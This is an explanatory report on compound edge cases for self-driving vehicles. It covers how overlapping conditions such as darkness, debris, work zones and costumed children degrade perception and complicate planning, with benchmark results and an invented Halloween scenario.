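# Compound edge cases for self-driving vehicles: how they should be handled and how they are assessed

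## What a compound edge case is

A compound edge case is a driving situation in which two or more unusual conditions occur together and affect each other. For example, a self-driving vehicle may handle a ladder in the road, a closed lane, and darkness separately but fail when all three occur together, because darkness delays detection of the ladder and the lane closure leaves no room to steer around it.

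### The vehicle and the conditions it is built for

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. It handles the whole driving task, which according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) includes steering, accelerating, decelerating and signalling. In June 2026 a UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for such systems, which require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules are in two legal texts, one of which is still a draft. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July.

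An ADS's driving stack is the set of parts that turn sensor readings into movement. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply the readings. Perception software detects objects in the readings and classifies them as, for example, cars, cones or pedestrians. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, a planner picks a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. An error at one stage affects the later ones. If perception software classifies a crouching child as a traffic barrel, prediction software will estimate that the child will stay still, and the planner will leave too small a gap. Some developers now train one neural network to do most of this work, from sensor data to path, which is called end-to-end learning.

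An ADS's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather, times and other conditions in which its developer means it to drive. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, uses a definition from the engineering association SAE. It covers limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. An ODD defined this way mostly lists conditions one at a time. If the list allows city streets, night driving and work zones (stretches of road under construction or repair), the vehicle may drive through all three at once unless the ODD excludes that combination. A compound edge case can therefore occur entirely within the ODD.

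### Edge cases and corner cases

Researchers have no agreed definition of an edge case. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, a survey by Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), defines it as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention. Rare situations in this sense still occur often enough to cause problems for a full-sized fleet. The survey also cites Vater and colleagues, who define an edge case as having one parameter at an extreme, such as exceptionally poor visibility, and a corner case as a combination of conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking.

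Few authors keep to this distinction. Rahmani and colleagues cover both kinds in their survey because the literature uses the two terms interchangeably, and an earlier review, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), also found that many papers treat them as synonyms. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Bolte and colleagues define a corner case as a relevant object, in a relevant location, that the system could not predict, with no mention of combinations. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, has described corner cases in two different ways. A paper of his quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) describes them as combinations of normal operating parameters, while a 2026 essay of his describes them as two or more values reaching an edge at the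 same time.

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (July 2026) argues that a situation is an edge case for a vehicle if the vehicle's training data under-represent it, whether or not people find it unusual and even if it is objectively common. Bright yellow clothing is common at roadworks, for example, but Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people wearing it, apparently because the system's training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

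Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define the same idea mathematically but call it a "corner case". Let D be the labelled images used to train a model, and let P_D(x, y) be the density of those data at image x with label y. A new image x with correct label y is a corner case if and only if P_D(x, y) ≈ 0. They point out that an older, example-based catalogue lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the automated systems BMW and Daimler brought to market operate only in traffic jams.

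Defining edge cases by training data lets engineers check whether a situation is one. The definition suits compound cases because the data can include many examples of each condition but none of the combination. An awkward consequence, which Koopman accepts, is that any driving mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. Koopman concedes in a footnote that some readers will object. For example, Tech Brew reported in February 2026 that trouble around school buses often does not count as an edge case because such buses are relatively common, but under Koopman's definition it would. Koopman also cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for its buses, which suggests that scarce data do not always fully explain a failure.

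Safety engineers use a separate term from the standard ISO 21448, "triggering condition", for a condition in the outside world that exposes a limitation of the system and can lead to harm without any part being broken. Low sun that dazzles a camera would be an example. Rahmani and colleagues call edge cases prime examples of triggering conditions, though being rare is not enough to make something a triggering condition. A strange object far from the drivable area is an anomaly but will probably not trigger anything.

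### Out-of-distribution data and the long tail

In machine learning, a situation is out-of-distribution when it is statistically unlike a model's training data. Koopman gives the example of a vehicle trained on dry roads and wet roads, which form two clusters of data. A road that is still damp after rain lies between the clusters, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, and the model has no basis for responding to it.

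Koopman considers a third possibility trickier. Some events belong to the ordinary world that the data should represent, but are so rare that a finite sample misses them. A dry road made slippery by oil or sand is an example. Such events form the long tail, or heavy tail, which consists of a very large number of situations that are each improbable but whose combined risk is too big to ignore.

Koopman (2018) used a hypothetical example to show how a long tail limits testing. In each of two worlds, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average, and the developer tests for a billion miles. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Testing reveals every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second world has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, so testing reveals only about 1%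 of them, or roughly 1,000. If the engineers fix all of these perfectly, 99,000 kinds remain, and the average distance between surprises rises by only about 1%, from 1 million miles to about 1.01 million (100 billion ÷ 99,000).

Whether situations on real roads follow a heavy-tailed distribution is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his own slide. Combinations are one reason to lean towards thinking they do. Twenty separate conditions can form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, even if none of the conditions is exotic. In Tech Brew, Jeremy Carlson, who leads autonomous-driving research at S&P Global Mobility, compared the problem to the word game Mad Libs, with the blanks filled by strange things that can occur together at one intersection. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, also told Tech Brew that collecting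 every case in advance will not work, and that vehicles need to reason about situations they have never met.

### New combinations of ordinary things

Koopman's main example of a combination contains only a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any good training set will include. In one version, the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it. The vehicle should stop, wait for the pedestrian to cross if they intend to, and then drive on. In the other version, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the vehicle should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to the side marked "slow".

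An image of a person holding a sign on a pole may be nearly identical to one of a person standing beside a permanent sign, but the correct behaviour differs completely. The vehicle may have to infer whether the pole is planted in the ground from indirect clues such as high-visibility clothing or a work zone, although the person may not be wearing such clothing and the work zone may be just around the corner. A detailed map could show whether a permanent sign stands there, but maps have errors and some vehicles have none for the area.

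Schmidt and colleagues make a related point about perception. A known object in an unusual place acts like an unknown object for a model that is sensitive to location, but it is not a corner case for a model that ignores location. Ignoring location can still cause mistakes. The meaning of the worker's sign depends on where it is and what is supporting it, so a vehicle can detect all three objects correctly and still do the wrong thing.

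People misread combinations too, but they often notice that something is unusual. Koopman recalls driving towards a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, with an apparently clear gap between them. The dog was standing on its hind legs, which seemed odd enough to slow down for. It was straining against a cable leash that stretched across the gap and was too thin to see from the car.

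### Four ways in which conditions combine

One condition can hide another, leaving the car less time to respond. Darkness, for example, can hide debris. Suppose a car's sensors detect a ladder on the road from 80 metres away by day but only 40 metres by night. At 35 mph, or about 15.6 metres per second, the time before the car reaches the ladder falls from 5.1 seconds to 2.6.

How much a hazard is masked depends on the system as well as the weather, so the same two conditions can compound for one system and hardly interact for another. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to road images containing lost objects, then ran two detection networks on them. They measured each network's false-positive rate, the share of ordinary image area it wrongly flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the obstacle area. The lightest fog raised one network's rate from 26.1% to 45.4%, while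 the other's stayed near 16%. In the densest fog, the first network's rate was 40.8%, lower than in the lightest fog. The fog was synthetic and the test covered only images, so these figures are weak evidence about crash risk.

In other cases the vehicle perceives everything correctly, but its response to one condition worsens another. A vehicle can reasonably steer around debris, and it should stay out of a closed lane. But if the only free space beside the debris is in the closed lane, swerving takes the vehicle into the work zone, where there may be workers, equipment or an open trench. Vehicles can also enter closed lanes when there is no debris to avoid, as Waymo's robotaxis have done on freeways.

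In the example of the worker's stop sign, one condition changes the meaning of another. Koopman gives more examples from around schools. A crossing guard's paddle means stay stopped when the guard holds it out, but has no meaning when it hangs at the guard's side. A stop sign folded flat against a school bus does not apply. A pupil wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it is a pedestrian, and it is dangerous for a vehicle to give the printed sign priority over the person.

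Conditions may also occur together because they share a cause. On Halloween, children walk the streets in costumes after dark, and more pedestrians die than on ordinary evenings. Treating such conditions as independent badly underestimates how often they coincide. Suppose, for illustration, that crowds of children walk in the road after dark on one evening in 365, and that people wear full-body costumes outdoors on one evening in 365. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one evening in 133,225, or once in 365 years, but the two actually coincide every year on 31 October.

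### The Halloween scene

All four effects can occur in one invented example, the Halloween scene. It is 8 pm on 31 October on a city street with a 35 mph limit. Barrels close one lane, and a concrete barrier replaces them further along. A ladder is lying in the open lane. A road worker and a loose dog are at the site. The work has also closed the pavement, so children are walking around the closed section, one dressed in black and another in an inflatable dinosaur costume.

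Little in this scene is unusual apart from the dinosaur, and even that has a precedent. In a Halloween post, Waymo (2019) gave the example of a group of people dressed as dinosaurs and dancing on a corner, an unfamiliar event that its system would recognise as strange and approach more cautiously. It also said that its cars drove more conservatively around children, and it still had trained drivers on board that night. Extra caution is a sensible default, but it does not determine where the vehicle should go on this street, since moving away from the children may mean moving towards the barrier, and the ladder blocks the way ahead.

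The barrier also matters because a child behind it may not appear in the current sensor data. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish such cases from those that better coverage of single images could solve. The vehicle has to use earlier images or general knowledge to infer that a child may be there, much as a driver slows beside parked cars because children can run out between them.

The worker is on the road to do a job rather than to travel, and may direct traffic or step back and forth across the edge of the closure. The dog has no route to follow. The children are walking from door to door and are in the roadway only because the pavement is closed, but any of them may stop or run back to a friend. Prediction software trained mainly on people and vehicles travelling to a destination could misjudge all of them.

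According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed during UN negotiations in May 2026 that the draft regulation's definition of "Other Road User" include animals. Other experts replied that an annex already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the proposal to a July meeting in Brussels.

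## Detecting debris, lane closures and costumed people in the dark

The vehicle in the Halloween scene has to detect the ladder, the barrels and barrier, the worker, the dog and the children before it can choose a manoeuvre. It can miss any of them because the sensors receive too little signal or because the software misreads an adequate one. Better sensors or a lower speed help when the signal is weak, while software errors usually require different training data or a different method.

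### What each sensor loses

At 8 pm on 31 October, a camera depends on light from headlights and street lamps, and the child in black reflects little of it. The camera can use a longer exposure, which blurs moving people, or amplify the weak signal, which also amplifies the noise.

Lidar sends out its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. The 2021 review *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* reported that lidar appeared less sensitive than cameras to shadow, sunlight and night. Reflective paint helps lane markings stand out in lidar data, though how brightly a sign shows up depends on its angle.

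Lidar's weakness is that it samples a scene sparsely. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded road obstacles with a lidar that has 128 beams spread over 45 degrees vertically. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are 25 cm apart at 40 metres and 49 cm apart at 80 metres. If the ladder lies across the lane and stands 10 cm above the road, a single sweep has about a 40% chance of putting a beam on its front edge at 40 metres, and about 20% at 80 metres. At 35 mph and 20 sweeps a second, the car moves 0.8 metres between sweeps, so a beam will soon land on the ladder. Even then, the software may have only a thin line of points just above the road surface.

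A retroreflector sends light straight back towards its source, which is why safety vests shine in headlights. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) reports that the strong returns from retroreflectors spread into neighbouring pixels of a lidar image as glare, even when the reflector filled only one pixel. Larger reflectors caused more glare, but their colour made almost no difference.

*VisionSIM* (2026) describes another effect in a lidar that counts single photons. After a detector element registers a photon, it cannot detect another for about 11 nanoseconds, so a strong early return hides later ones and distorts the measured distance. In that time, light can travel to an object 1.65 metres away and back, so glare from a barrel's reflective bands could in principle hide part of a child standing just behind and to one side of it. This is an inference from a laboratory test with a stop sign,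 and other lidar designs may behave differently.

Radar also works in the dark, but it locates objects coarsely. It may detect a metal ladder without showing whether the ladder is lying on the road or hanging above it. Radio waves mostly pass through thin fabric and air, so radar should detect the child inside the dinosaur costume, while the cameras and lidar detect the costume's surface. The software then has to match both detections to one person. These expectations come from basic physics, not from tests on costumes. Bad weather would make all of this harder. *VLM-CASE* (2026) notes that rain, fog and snow weaken and scatter the signals of all three sensors and shorten the range at which they detect other road users.

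### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

Most perception networks assign every object, pixel or lidar point to one of a fixed list of classes. The list in *DriveOSS* has 19 classes, including car, person, fence, pole and road, but no ladder, dog or traffic barrel. For each point, a network computes a raw score z_c for every class c and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

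p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The probabilities always sum to 1 over the listed classes, so the network has to label a point on the ladder as a fence, a pole or, worst of all, road. Networks that draw boxes around objects can instead give every class a low score, and the software then discards the ladder as background. The child in the dinosaur costume does have a class, "person", but a network trained on people with visible arms and legs may score that class too low to draw a box.

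An occupancy grid detects obstacles without classifying them. The software divides the space around the car into cells and keeps, for each cell, a probability p that something solid is there. Each sensor reading multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by some factor. If a cell starts at p = 0.5, which is odds of 1, and each lidar return from it multiplies the odds by 7/3, then after three returns the odds are 12.7 and p is 0.93. The planner can then treat the cell as blocked, whatever is in it. A beam that passes through the cell lowers the odds again. The road surface also returns light, so the software has to ignore anything below some height limit, and it may miss a ladder lying on the road that is only 10 cm high.

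Anomaly segmentation keeps the classes but adds a score for how badly each pixel or point fits them, and the software flags those whose score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is one minus the highest class probability. If the network gives a point on a ladder probabilities of 0.4 for fence, 0.35 for pole and 0.25 for road, the score is 0.6. If it wrongly gives road 0.95, the score is only 0.05 and the software misses the ladder. Another score, "rejected by all", is high when the point fits none of the known classes.

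Both methods can keep the car from driving into the ladder, but neither gives the planner the information it needs to distinguish a child who may run from a cardboard box that the car could safely hit.

### Debris

*Lost and Found* is a long-standing test of debris detection with 1,203 evaluation images of small obstacles on roads. Schmidt and colleagues ran two networks on it, and the better one, Prior2Former, reached an average precision of 66.6%. Average precision is the share of flagged area that is actually obstacle, averaged over all levels of recall.

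Scores of this kind can make a system look better than it is. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that the standard benchmarks count only pixels on the road and pavement. A network that also flags trees and buildings scores no worse, though a real car would have to deal with those false alarms.

*DriveOSS*, from October 2026, is closer to the Halloween scene. Yan and colleagues recorded real ladders, shovels, metal barriers, chairs and boxes on or beside roads, in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. They placed some objects and came across others by chance. None of the networks was trained with such objects labelled as unknown. The best method, LIDO, wrongly flagged 32.66% of ordinary lidar points when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the points on unknown objects.

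At that rate, false alarms far outnumber correct detections, because unknown objects fill so little of a scan. Assume a scan of 100,000 points, 370 of them on unknown objects (a share chosen to fit the benchmark's results). LIDO would correctly flag about 350 points and wrongly flag about 32,500. The overlap between the flagged points and the points actually on unknown objects would be about 1%, and Yan and colleagues measured 1.07% with a threshold fixed in advance. The false alarms also lowered accuracy on classes that LIDO already handled. Its overlap score for road fell from 56.52% to 38.76% once the software relabelled high-scoring points as unknown. A planner that received this output directly would register obstacles all over an empty street.

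Adding cameras did not reliably help. In one network, a camera branch raised the average score for known classes from 34.98% to 48.44% on familiar kinds of scene, but lowered it from 31.11% to 28.46% on scenes with unknown objects. It also made unknown objects harder to separate from known ones under all five scoring methods. Yan and colleagues suggest that camera features make a network more sensitive to changes in conditions.

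The benchmark tests one frame at a time, whereas a vehicle can combine many frames, so it probably understates what a good ADS can do. It provides almost no evidence on detecting ladders at night, because only two of the 16 test sequences were recorded at night, those two hold under 4% of the points on unknown objects, and Yan and colleagues do not report results by condition.

A crash in September 2025 shows the same problem on a real road. Two Tesla enthusiasts set out from San Diego to cross the United States with the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software driving. About 60 miles into the trip, their Model Y hit a piece of metal at roughly 75 mph without braking or swerving (Dnistran, 2025, *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive*). The repair estimate exceeded $22,000, most of it for a battery that Tesla replaced under warranty because of a pre-existing fault.

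According to Futurism's *Bumpy Road*, the object is clearly visible in the video, so darkness does not explain why the car failed to avoid it. The same article reports that the passenger first said it looked like roadkill. Press reports later disagreed about what it was, with Dnistran calling it a ramp and Futurism a girder, but the car did not need to identify the object to avoid it. It is unclear from the video whether the software failed to detect the object or detected it and judged it harmless, and those faults would need different fixes. The human driver, who is responsible for supervising the system, did not avoid the object either.

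One crash is not enough to calculate a failure rate, but similar failures have been reported. Jalopnik cited a test by the car-review company Edmunds in which a 2026 Model Y did not avoid debris and the tester had to steer around it. In *Systematizing the Unusual*, Czarnecki (2026) lists collisions with unusual debris among recent incidents involving robotaxis and partly automated cars, and notes that public driving datasets consist overwhelmingly of uneventful driving.

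### Cones, signs and shifted lanes

Work zones were almost as scarce in the older data. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) report in *ROADWork Dataset* that nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, contains only 19 sequences with work zones. They assembled 7,416 images from 18 US cities and labelled 15 kinds of object, including cones, barrels, barriers, arrow boards and workers.

Two open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for whatever a text prompt names and so should not need special training, scored 2.9 and 4.2 out of 100 for average precision. A conventional network scored about 30 after training on the new images. In *WorkIng* (October 2026), Xie, Rößle and colleagues reached 38.0 on the same test with a newer network, and 43.2 after adding simulated work zones to the training data. For small objects the score was still only 21.0. A barrel takes up few pixels at the distance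 where a car would ideally start to change lanes, so this is the most important weakness as the car approaches a work zone.

Temporary signs are harder to interpret than to detect. Ghosh and colleagues catalogued 360 different texts and 62 graphics on 8,242 temporary signs and message boards. Some signs apply only to pedestrians or delivery vehicles, and others make sense only when read with another sign. One of their videos shows a real case of Koopman's worker with a stop sign. The worker turns the sign to "slow" as a truck passes.

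If the vehicle's map still shows the lanes from before the roadworks, the vehicle has to infer a path from the cones and barriers. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks to predict the path that a human driver had taken through each work zone. About 75% of the predicted paths were within half a degree of the real one, as were 54% of the predicted end points. Half a degree is about 35 cm at 40 metres, which is tolerable in an ordinary lane but uncomfortable beside a concrete barrier. *WorkDrive* (2026) extends the dataset with written reasons that connect the objects in a scene to a driving decision, because earlier data recorded where a car went but not why.

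Nearly all the ROADWork images show daytime scenes in good weather. Xie and colleagues filled part of the gap by driving 32 km through roadworks on a German motorway, 19.3 km by day and 12.7 km by night. They tested three detectors, one using lidar, one using cameras and one using both. The table gives a standard score out of 100 for finding objects and locating them accurately. Some versions were trained on data from the work zone itself, others only on a general driving dataset.

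| Detector | Work-zone training, day | Work-zone training, night | General training, day | General training, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 79.4 | 81.6 | 55.8 | 48.9 |
| PETR (cameras) | 43.5 | 44.0 | 22.4 | 15.2 |
| BEVFusion (both) | 76.6 | 77.7 | 15.7 | 24.5 |

After work-zone training, the detectors with lidar did far better than the camera detector, both day and night. General training was a poor substitute for work-zone training for every detector, and with it the combined camera and lidar detector did worse than lidar alone. When Xie and colleagues added both the general data and simulated work zones to the real ones, the combined detector rose to 85.0 by day and 87.7 by night, ahead of lidar by day and level with it at night. Cameras are therefore useful in work zones if the network is trained on enough varied examples.

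The high night scores should be read with caution because the training and test recordings come from the same stretch of motorway, so the test barriers resembled those in the training data. The night recordings also contain only two pedestrians, too few for Xie and colleagues to score. The strong results on trucks and barriers are therefore no evidence that the detector would find the worker in the Halloween scene.

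### People in the dark and in costume

Much of the evidence on detecting people at night comes from driver-assistance systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, compared the crash records of cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians, and found that cars with it had a 30% lower rate of pedestrian injury crashes. But IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* reported no difference in crash risk between the two groups at night on roads without streetlights.

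In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested how clothing and lighting affect these braking systems. They drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road in the dark. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Light towers added 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing.

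The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. With the mannequin in black and no street lighting, the Mazda slowed by 30% on low beams and 68% on high beams, while the Honda did not slow on low beams and slowed by 40% on high beams. More visible clothing did not reliably help, and neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the mannequin in reflective strips.

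A human driver recognises a person from the way reflective strips on their clothing move. Kidd, in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, said that the moving strips "probably confounded" the sensors, though the exact cause is unknown. Road workers wear similar clothing, so the worker in the Halloween scene could be hard to detect because of it. The Subaru had a near-perfect record, so the problem is not inherent in automatic braking. All three cars were ordinary consumer models, and a robotaxi with lidar may do better.

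There appears to be no published measurement of how well any ADS detects people in costumes, by day or by night. The IIHS test is the nearest evidence, but it used an adult mannequin and no clothing that changed the body's outline. A child in black is smaller than the mannequin, so the sensors have less to detect. An inflatable dinosaur costume makes a person larger but hides the legs and shoulders that a neural network may rely on to recognize people.

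*Expecting the Unexpected* (2017) was about training detectors for unusual pedestrians, but a 2022 survey, *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, still described variety in pedestrians' appearance as a crucial challenge that was "not widely discussed".

In its 2019 Halloween post, Waymo said that it was using 10 million miles of driving on public roads to teach its system to recognise pedestrians however they looked, including one dressed as a spider with eight arms. The post included camera footage from Arizona of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes. It gave no detection rates or distances, so it does not show how well the system worked. Waymo's vehicles and software have changed a great deal since then.

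After detecting a child, the vehicle has to predict whether the child will step into its path. Takken and You (2026), in *NightSteps*, point out that models that predict whether pedestrians intend to cross are trained mostly on daytime footage, and that little is known about how well they work at night. Their dataset of night-time dashcam video from six cities should make it possible to measure this. So far they have tested only general-purpose chatbots and human viewers on it, not driving software.

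### New objects and new light

Schmidt and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a scene can differ from the training data. A semantic shift introduces a new object into an otherwise normal-looking image, such as a ladder on a sunny street. In a covariate shift, the contents are familiar but the whole image looks different, as when fog covers a familiar street.

In their notation, P_X is the density of the training data over images x, and P_Y is the density over labels y. A semantic corner case has P_Y(y) ≈ 0, and the image patch containing the object is also unlike anything in training, but the image as a whole has P_X(x) > 0. A covariate corner case has P_X(x) ≈ 0 and P_Y(y) > 0. Both shifts occur together when both densities are close to zero, as with the ladder in the Halloween scene for a system trained only on daytime images without ladders. If the training data also included plenty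 of night driving but still no ladders, only the semantic shift would remain.

The dinosaur costume is harder to classify. Schmidt and colleagues count an unknown variant of a known category as a semantic shift, which would cover an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian. *Generalize or Detect?* (2024) treats changes in pedestrians' clothing as covariate shifts, because the object is still a person. A network should flag the costumed person as an unknown object under the first definition but still output "person" under the second. *Generalize or Detect?* found that anomaly methods often flag known objects as unknown just because their appearance has changed, so a child in a Halloween costume could be treated as an unidentified obstacle.

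The fog test by Schmidt and colleagues, which used the *Lost and Found* images, combined both shifts. The average precision of U3HS, the network whose false alarms rose, also fell, from 55.8% in clear air to 50.1% in the densest fog. Prior2Former's rose slightly, from 66.6% to 69.6%. Schmidt and colleagues describe Prior2Former as more robust but do not explain why fog should improve its score. They tested only fog, so the results do not show how darkness would affect either network.

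They also built a detector for covariate shifts. It averages a network's internal activations over an image into a single vector, then calculates that vector's density under a statistical model of the vectors from the training images. A low density means that the whole scene looks unfamiliar. After training on clear-weather street scenes, the detector had a false-positive rate of 0.33% on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. It performed much worse on light artificial fog, but that fog also harmed the perception networks least. Such a warning could prompt an ADS to slow down before it has identified a specific hazard.

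Averaging over the image can hide compound edge cases. Suppose the training data include night streets and workers by day, but never a worker at night. The averaged vector for an image of a worker at night may resemble that of any other night street, in which case the covariate detector won't flag it. A method that looks for unknown objects may not flag it either, because the label "worker" is familiar. Schmidt and colleagues did not test combinations like this, in which every part is familiar, though such combinations make up most of the Halloween scene.

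### Whether the losses add up

To find out whether two conditions together cost more than the sum of their separate costs, a tester needs four scores from the same detector. Let S₀ be its score in good conditions, S_A and S_B its scores with one condition present, and S_AB its score with both. The extra loss from the combination is

I = (S₀ − S_AB) − [(S₀ − S_A) + (S₀ − S_B)] = S_A + S_B − S₀ − S_AB

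The combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses if I is zero and exceeds it if I is positive. For example, suppose a detector scores 80 in good conditions, 70 in the dark and 65 in rain. Adding the losses of 10 and 15 predicts a score of 55 on a rainy night, so a measured score of 40 would mean an extra loss of 15.

Few published tests include all four scores. Several research groups train detectors on clear daytime images and test them on clear nights, rainy dusks, rainy nights and foggy days. *GIFT* (2026) reports a mean average precision of 58.3% in daytime fog, 65.9% at rainy dusk and 49.9% on rainy nights. Rainy nights are the hardest, but the score was higher at rainy dusk than in daytime fog, so two conditions are not always worse than one. None of the test sets contains rain in full daylight, so researchers cannot separate the effect of rain from the effect of darkness and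 calculate I.

The choice of detector matters as much as the weather. *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) reports 28.1% on rainy nights for one of its detectors, a little over half of *GIFT*'s figure. Better training seems to help most when difficult conditions combine. The method in *RT-SDGOD* (2026) improved on its baseline by 5.5 points on rainy nights but only 1.6 on clear nights.

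Simulation studies can vary one condition at a time, though they do not always report the results that way. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports extremely degraded perception on a simulated street with heavy cloud, moderate rain and fog, low light and a parked ambulance blocking part of the view. In another case, it attributes late, unsteady detection to the combined effect of rain and a vehicle in the way. These individual cases show that combinations can be dangerous, but not how much each condition contributed. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of artificially degraded driving video, applies exactly one fault to each clip, although its scripts can add several at once. Real images that isolate darkness are also becoming available. *DarkDriving* (2026) provides 9,538 matched pairs of day and night images from a closed test site.

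The work-zone scores from Xie and colleagues allow a rough calculation, not made in their paper, of how night and a lack of work-zone training combine. With work-zone training, the lidar detector scored 2.2 points higher at night than by day. Without it, the same detector scored 6.9 points lower at night, so the two conditions together lowered its score by about 9 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The camera detector shows an extra loss of nearly 8 points. The combined detector lost less than the sum, by a similar amount. Xie and colleagues warn against comparing day and night scores directly, because the night test leaves out rare classes. That omission applies both with and without work-zone training, which makes the calculation fairer but not exact.

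The clearest evidence from real vehicles is the test by Kidd and Spivey, because they tried every outfit under every level of street lighting. Extra lighting improved the Mazda's braking when the mannequin wore black, but the car did not slow at any lighting level when the mannequin wore reflective strips. The benefit of light depended on the clothing, so testing the two separately could not have predicted the result. The Subaru stopped in all but one trial, and slowed by more than 80% in that one, so the combinations that two of the cars handled badly made almost no difference to the third.

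## Choosing a manoeuvre when hazards call for different responses

Once the perception software has found the ladder, the barrels, the worker and the children, the planner must pick a path and a speed that suit all of them. In the Halloween scene, the car can't steer around the ladder without either entering the closed lane or crossing the centre line.

### How a planner compares paths

A planner typically generates a set of candidate paths, each with a speed at every point, and picks one several times a second. It can choose using hard constraints, weighted penalties or a learned policy, and real systems often mix these.

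A hard constraint, which might be never to pass within a metre of a person, rules out any path that breaks it. Constraints are easy to check, and an engineer can say exactly why the planner rejected a path. But if every path breaks a constraint, the planner has nothing left to choose from. Engineers can rank the constraints so that the planner breaks the least important one first, but then the ranking has to be right for combinations that nobody considered. Waymo's cars have driven into freeway work zones partly because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

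With weighted costs, the planner gives each path a total

J = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

and takes the path with the lowest J. Each c measures something undesirable about the path, such as seconds of delay or closeness to a barrel, and each weight w sets how much that matters.

Suppose, for illustration, that the planner assigns a penalty of 50 points to hitting the ladder and 30 to entering the closed lane. If the car can't stop in time and oncoming traffic fills the other lane, the planner will choose the closed lane, which is reasonable if the lane is empty. If the worker is in the lane and passing close to a person adds 15 points, the total is 45, still less than 50, so the planner steers the car past the worker to avoid a ladder. The penalties for entering the lane and passing the worker may each have worked well in tests of one hazard at a time, but adding them is a mistake because the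 danger of entering a closed lane depends on who is in it. A separate, much larger penalty for entering a closed lane with a person inside would fix this example, but an engineer has to think of the combination first.

The planning horizon also affects the choice. The planner in *Efficient Uncertainty-aware Decision-making for Automated Driving Using Guided Branching* (2020) has a horizon of up to 8 seconds. Suppose the car has stopped before the ladder, each second of waiting adds 1 penalty point, and crossing the centre line adds 20. Over 8 seconds, waiting adds only 8 points, so it always has the lowest penalty and the car never moves. Over 30 seconds, waiting adds 30 points, so the car crosses at once. Both results depend on the horizon and the penalties, not on whether crossing is safe.

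A learned policy is a neural network trained on recorded human driving, or on rewards in simulation, to output a path directly. It can learn trade-offs that engineers would struggle to express as weights. If the training data contain many drivers swerving around debris but none doing so beside a work zone, the network will still output a path in that situation, but it may be a poor guess. Finding out why the network produced that path is also harder than reading a list of costs.

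### The options in the Halloween scene

If the street has one oncoming lane beyond the centre line and children may be walking on either side of the open lane, the vehicle has five main options.

| Option | Barrier | Worker | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before the ladder | No conflict if the car brakes in its lane | Safe if the car stops short of the work area | Safe only if the car can stop within the distance at which it detects the child in black |
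| Drive over the ladder | A wheel may catch and turn the car towards the concrete | The ladder may slide or flip towards the worker | The same danger, with the car still moving among them |
| Pass through the closed lane | The concrete may leave the car no way back into its lane | The car enters a space where the worker expects no traffic | Barrels and equipment may hide a child until the last moment |
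| Cross the centre line | The car moves away from the barrier but may have to stay in the oncoming lane until the barrier ends | The worker gets more room | Children may be crossing from the far side, and oncoming headlights make the one in black harder to detect |
| Wait | No conflict | The worker may move the ladder or wave the car through | They have time to pass, though some may walk close around the car |

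Stopping before the ladder and waiting is the best first choice, because the other three options move the car towards people or concrete before it has enough information about the street. Stopping also leaves those options open. Driving over the ladder is the worst of the five, though it would be reasonable if the object were a flattened cardboard box.

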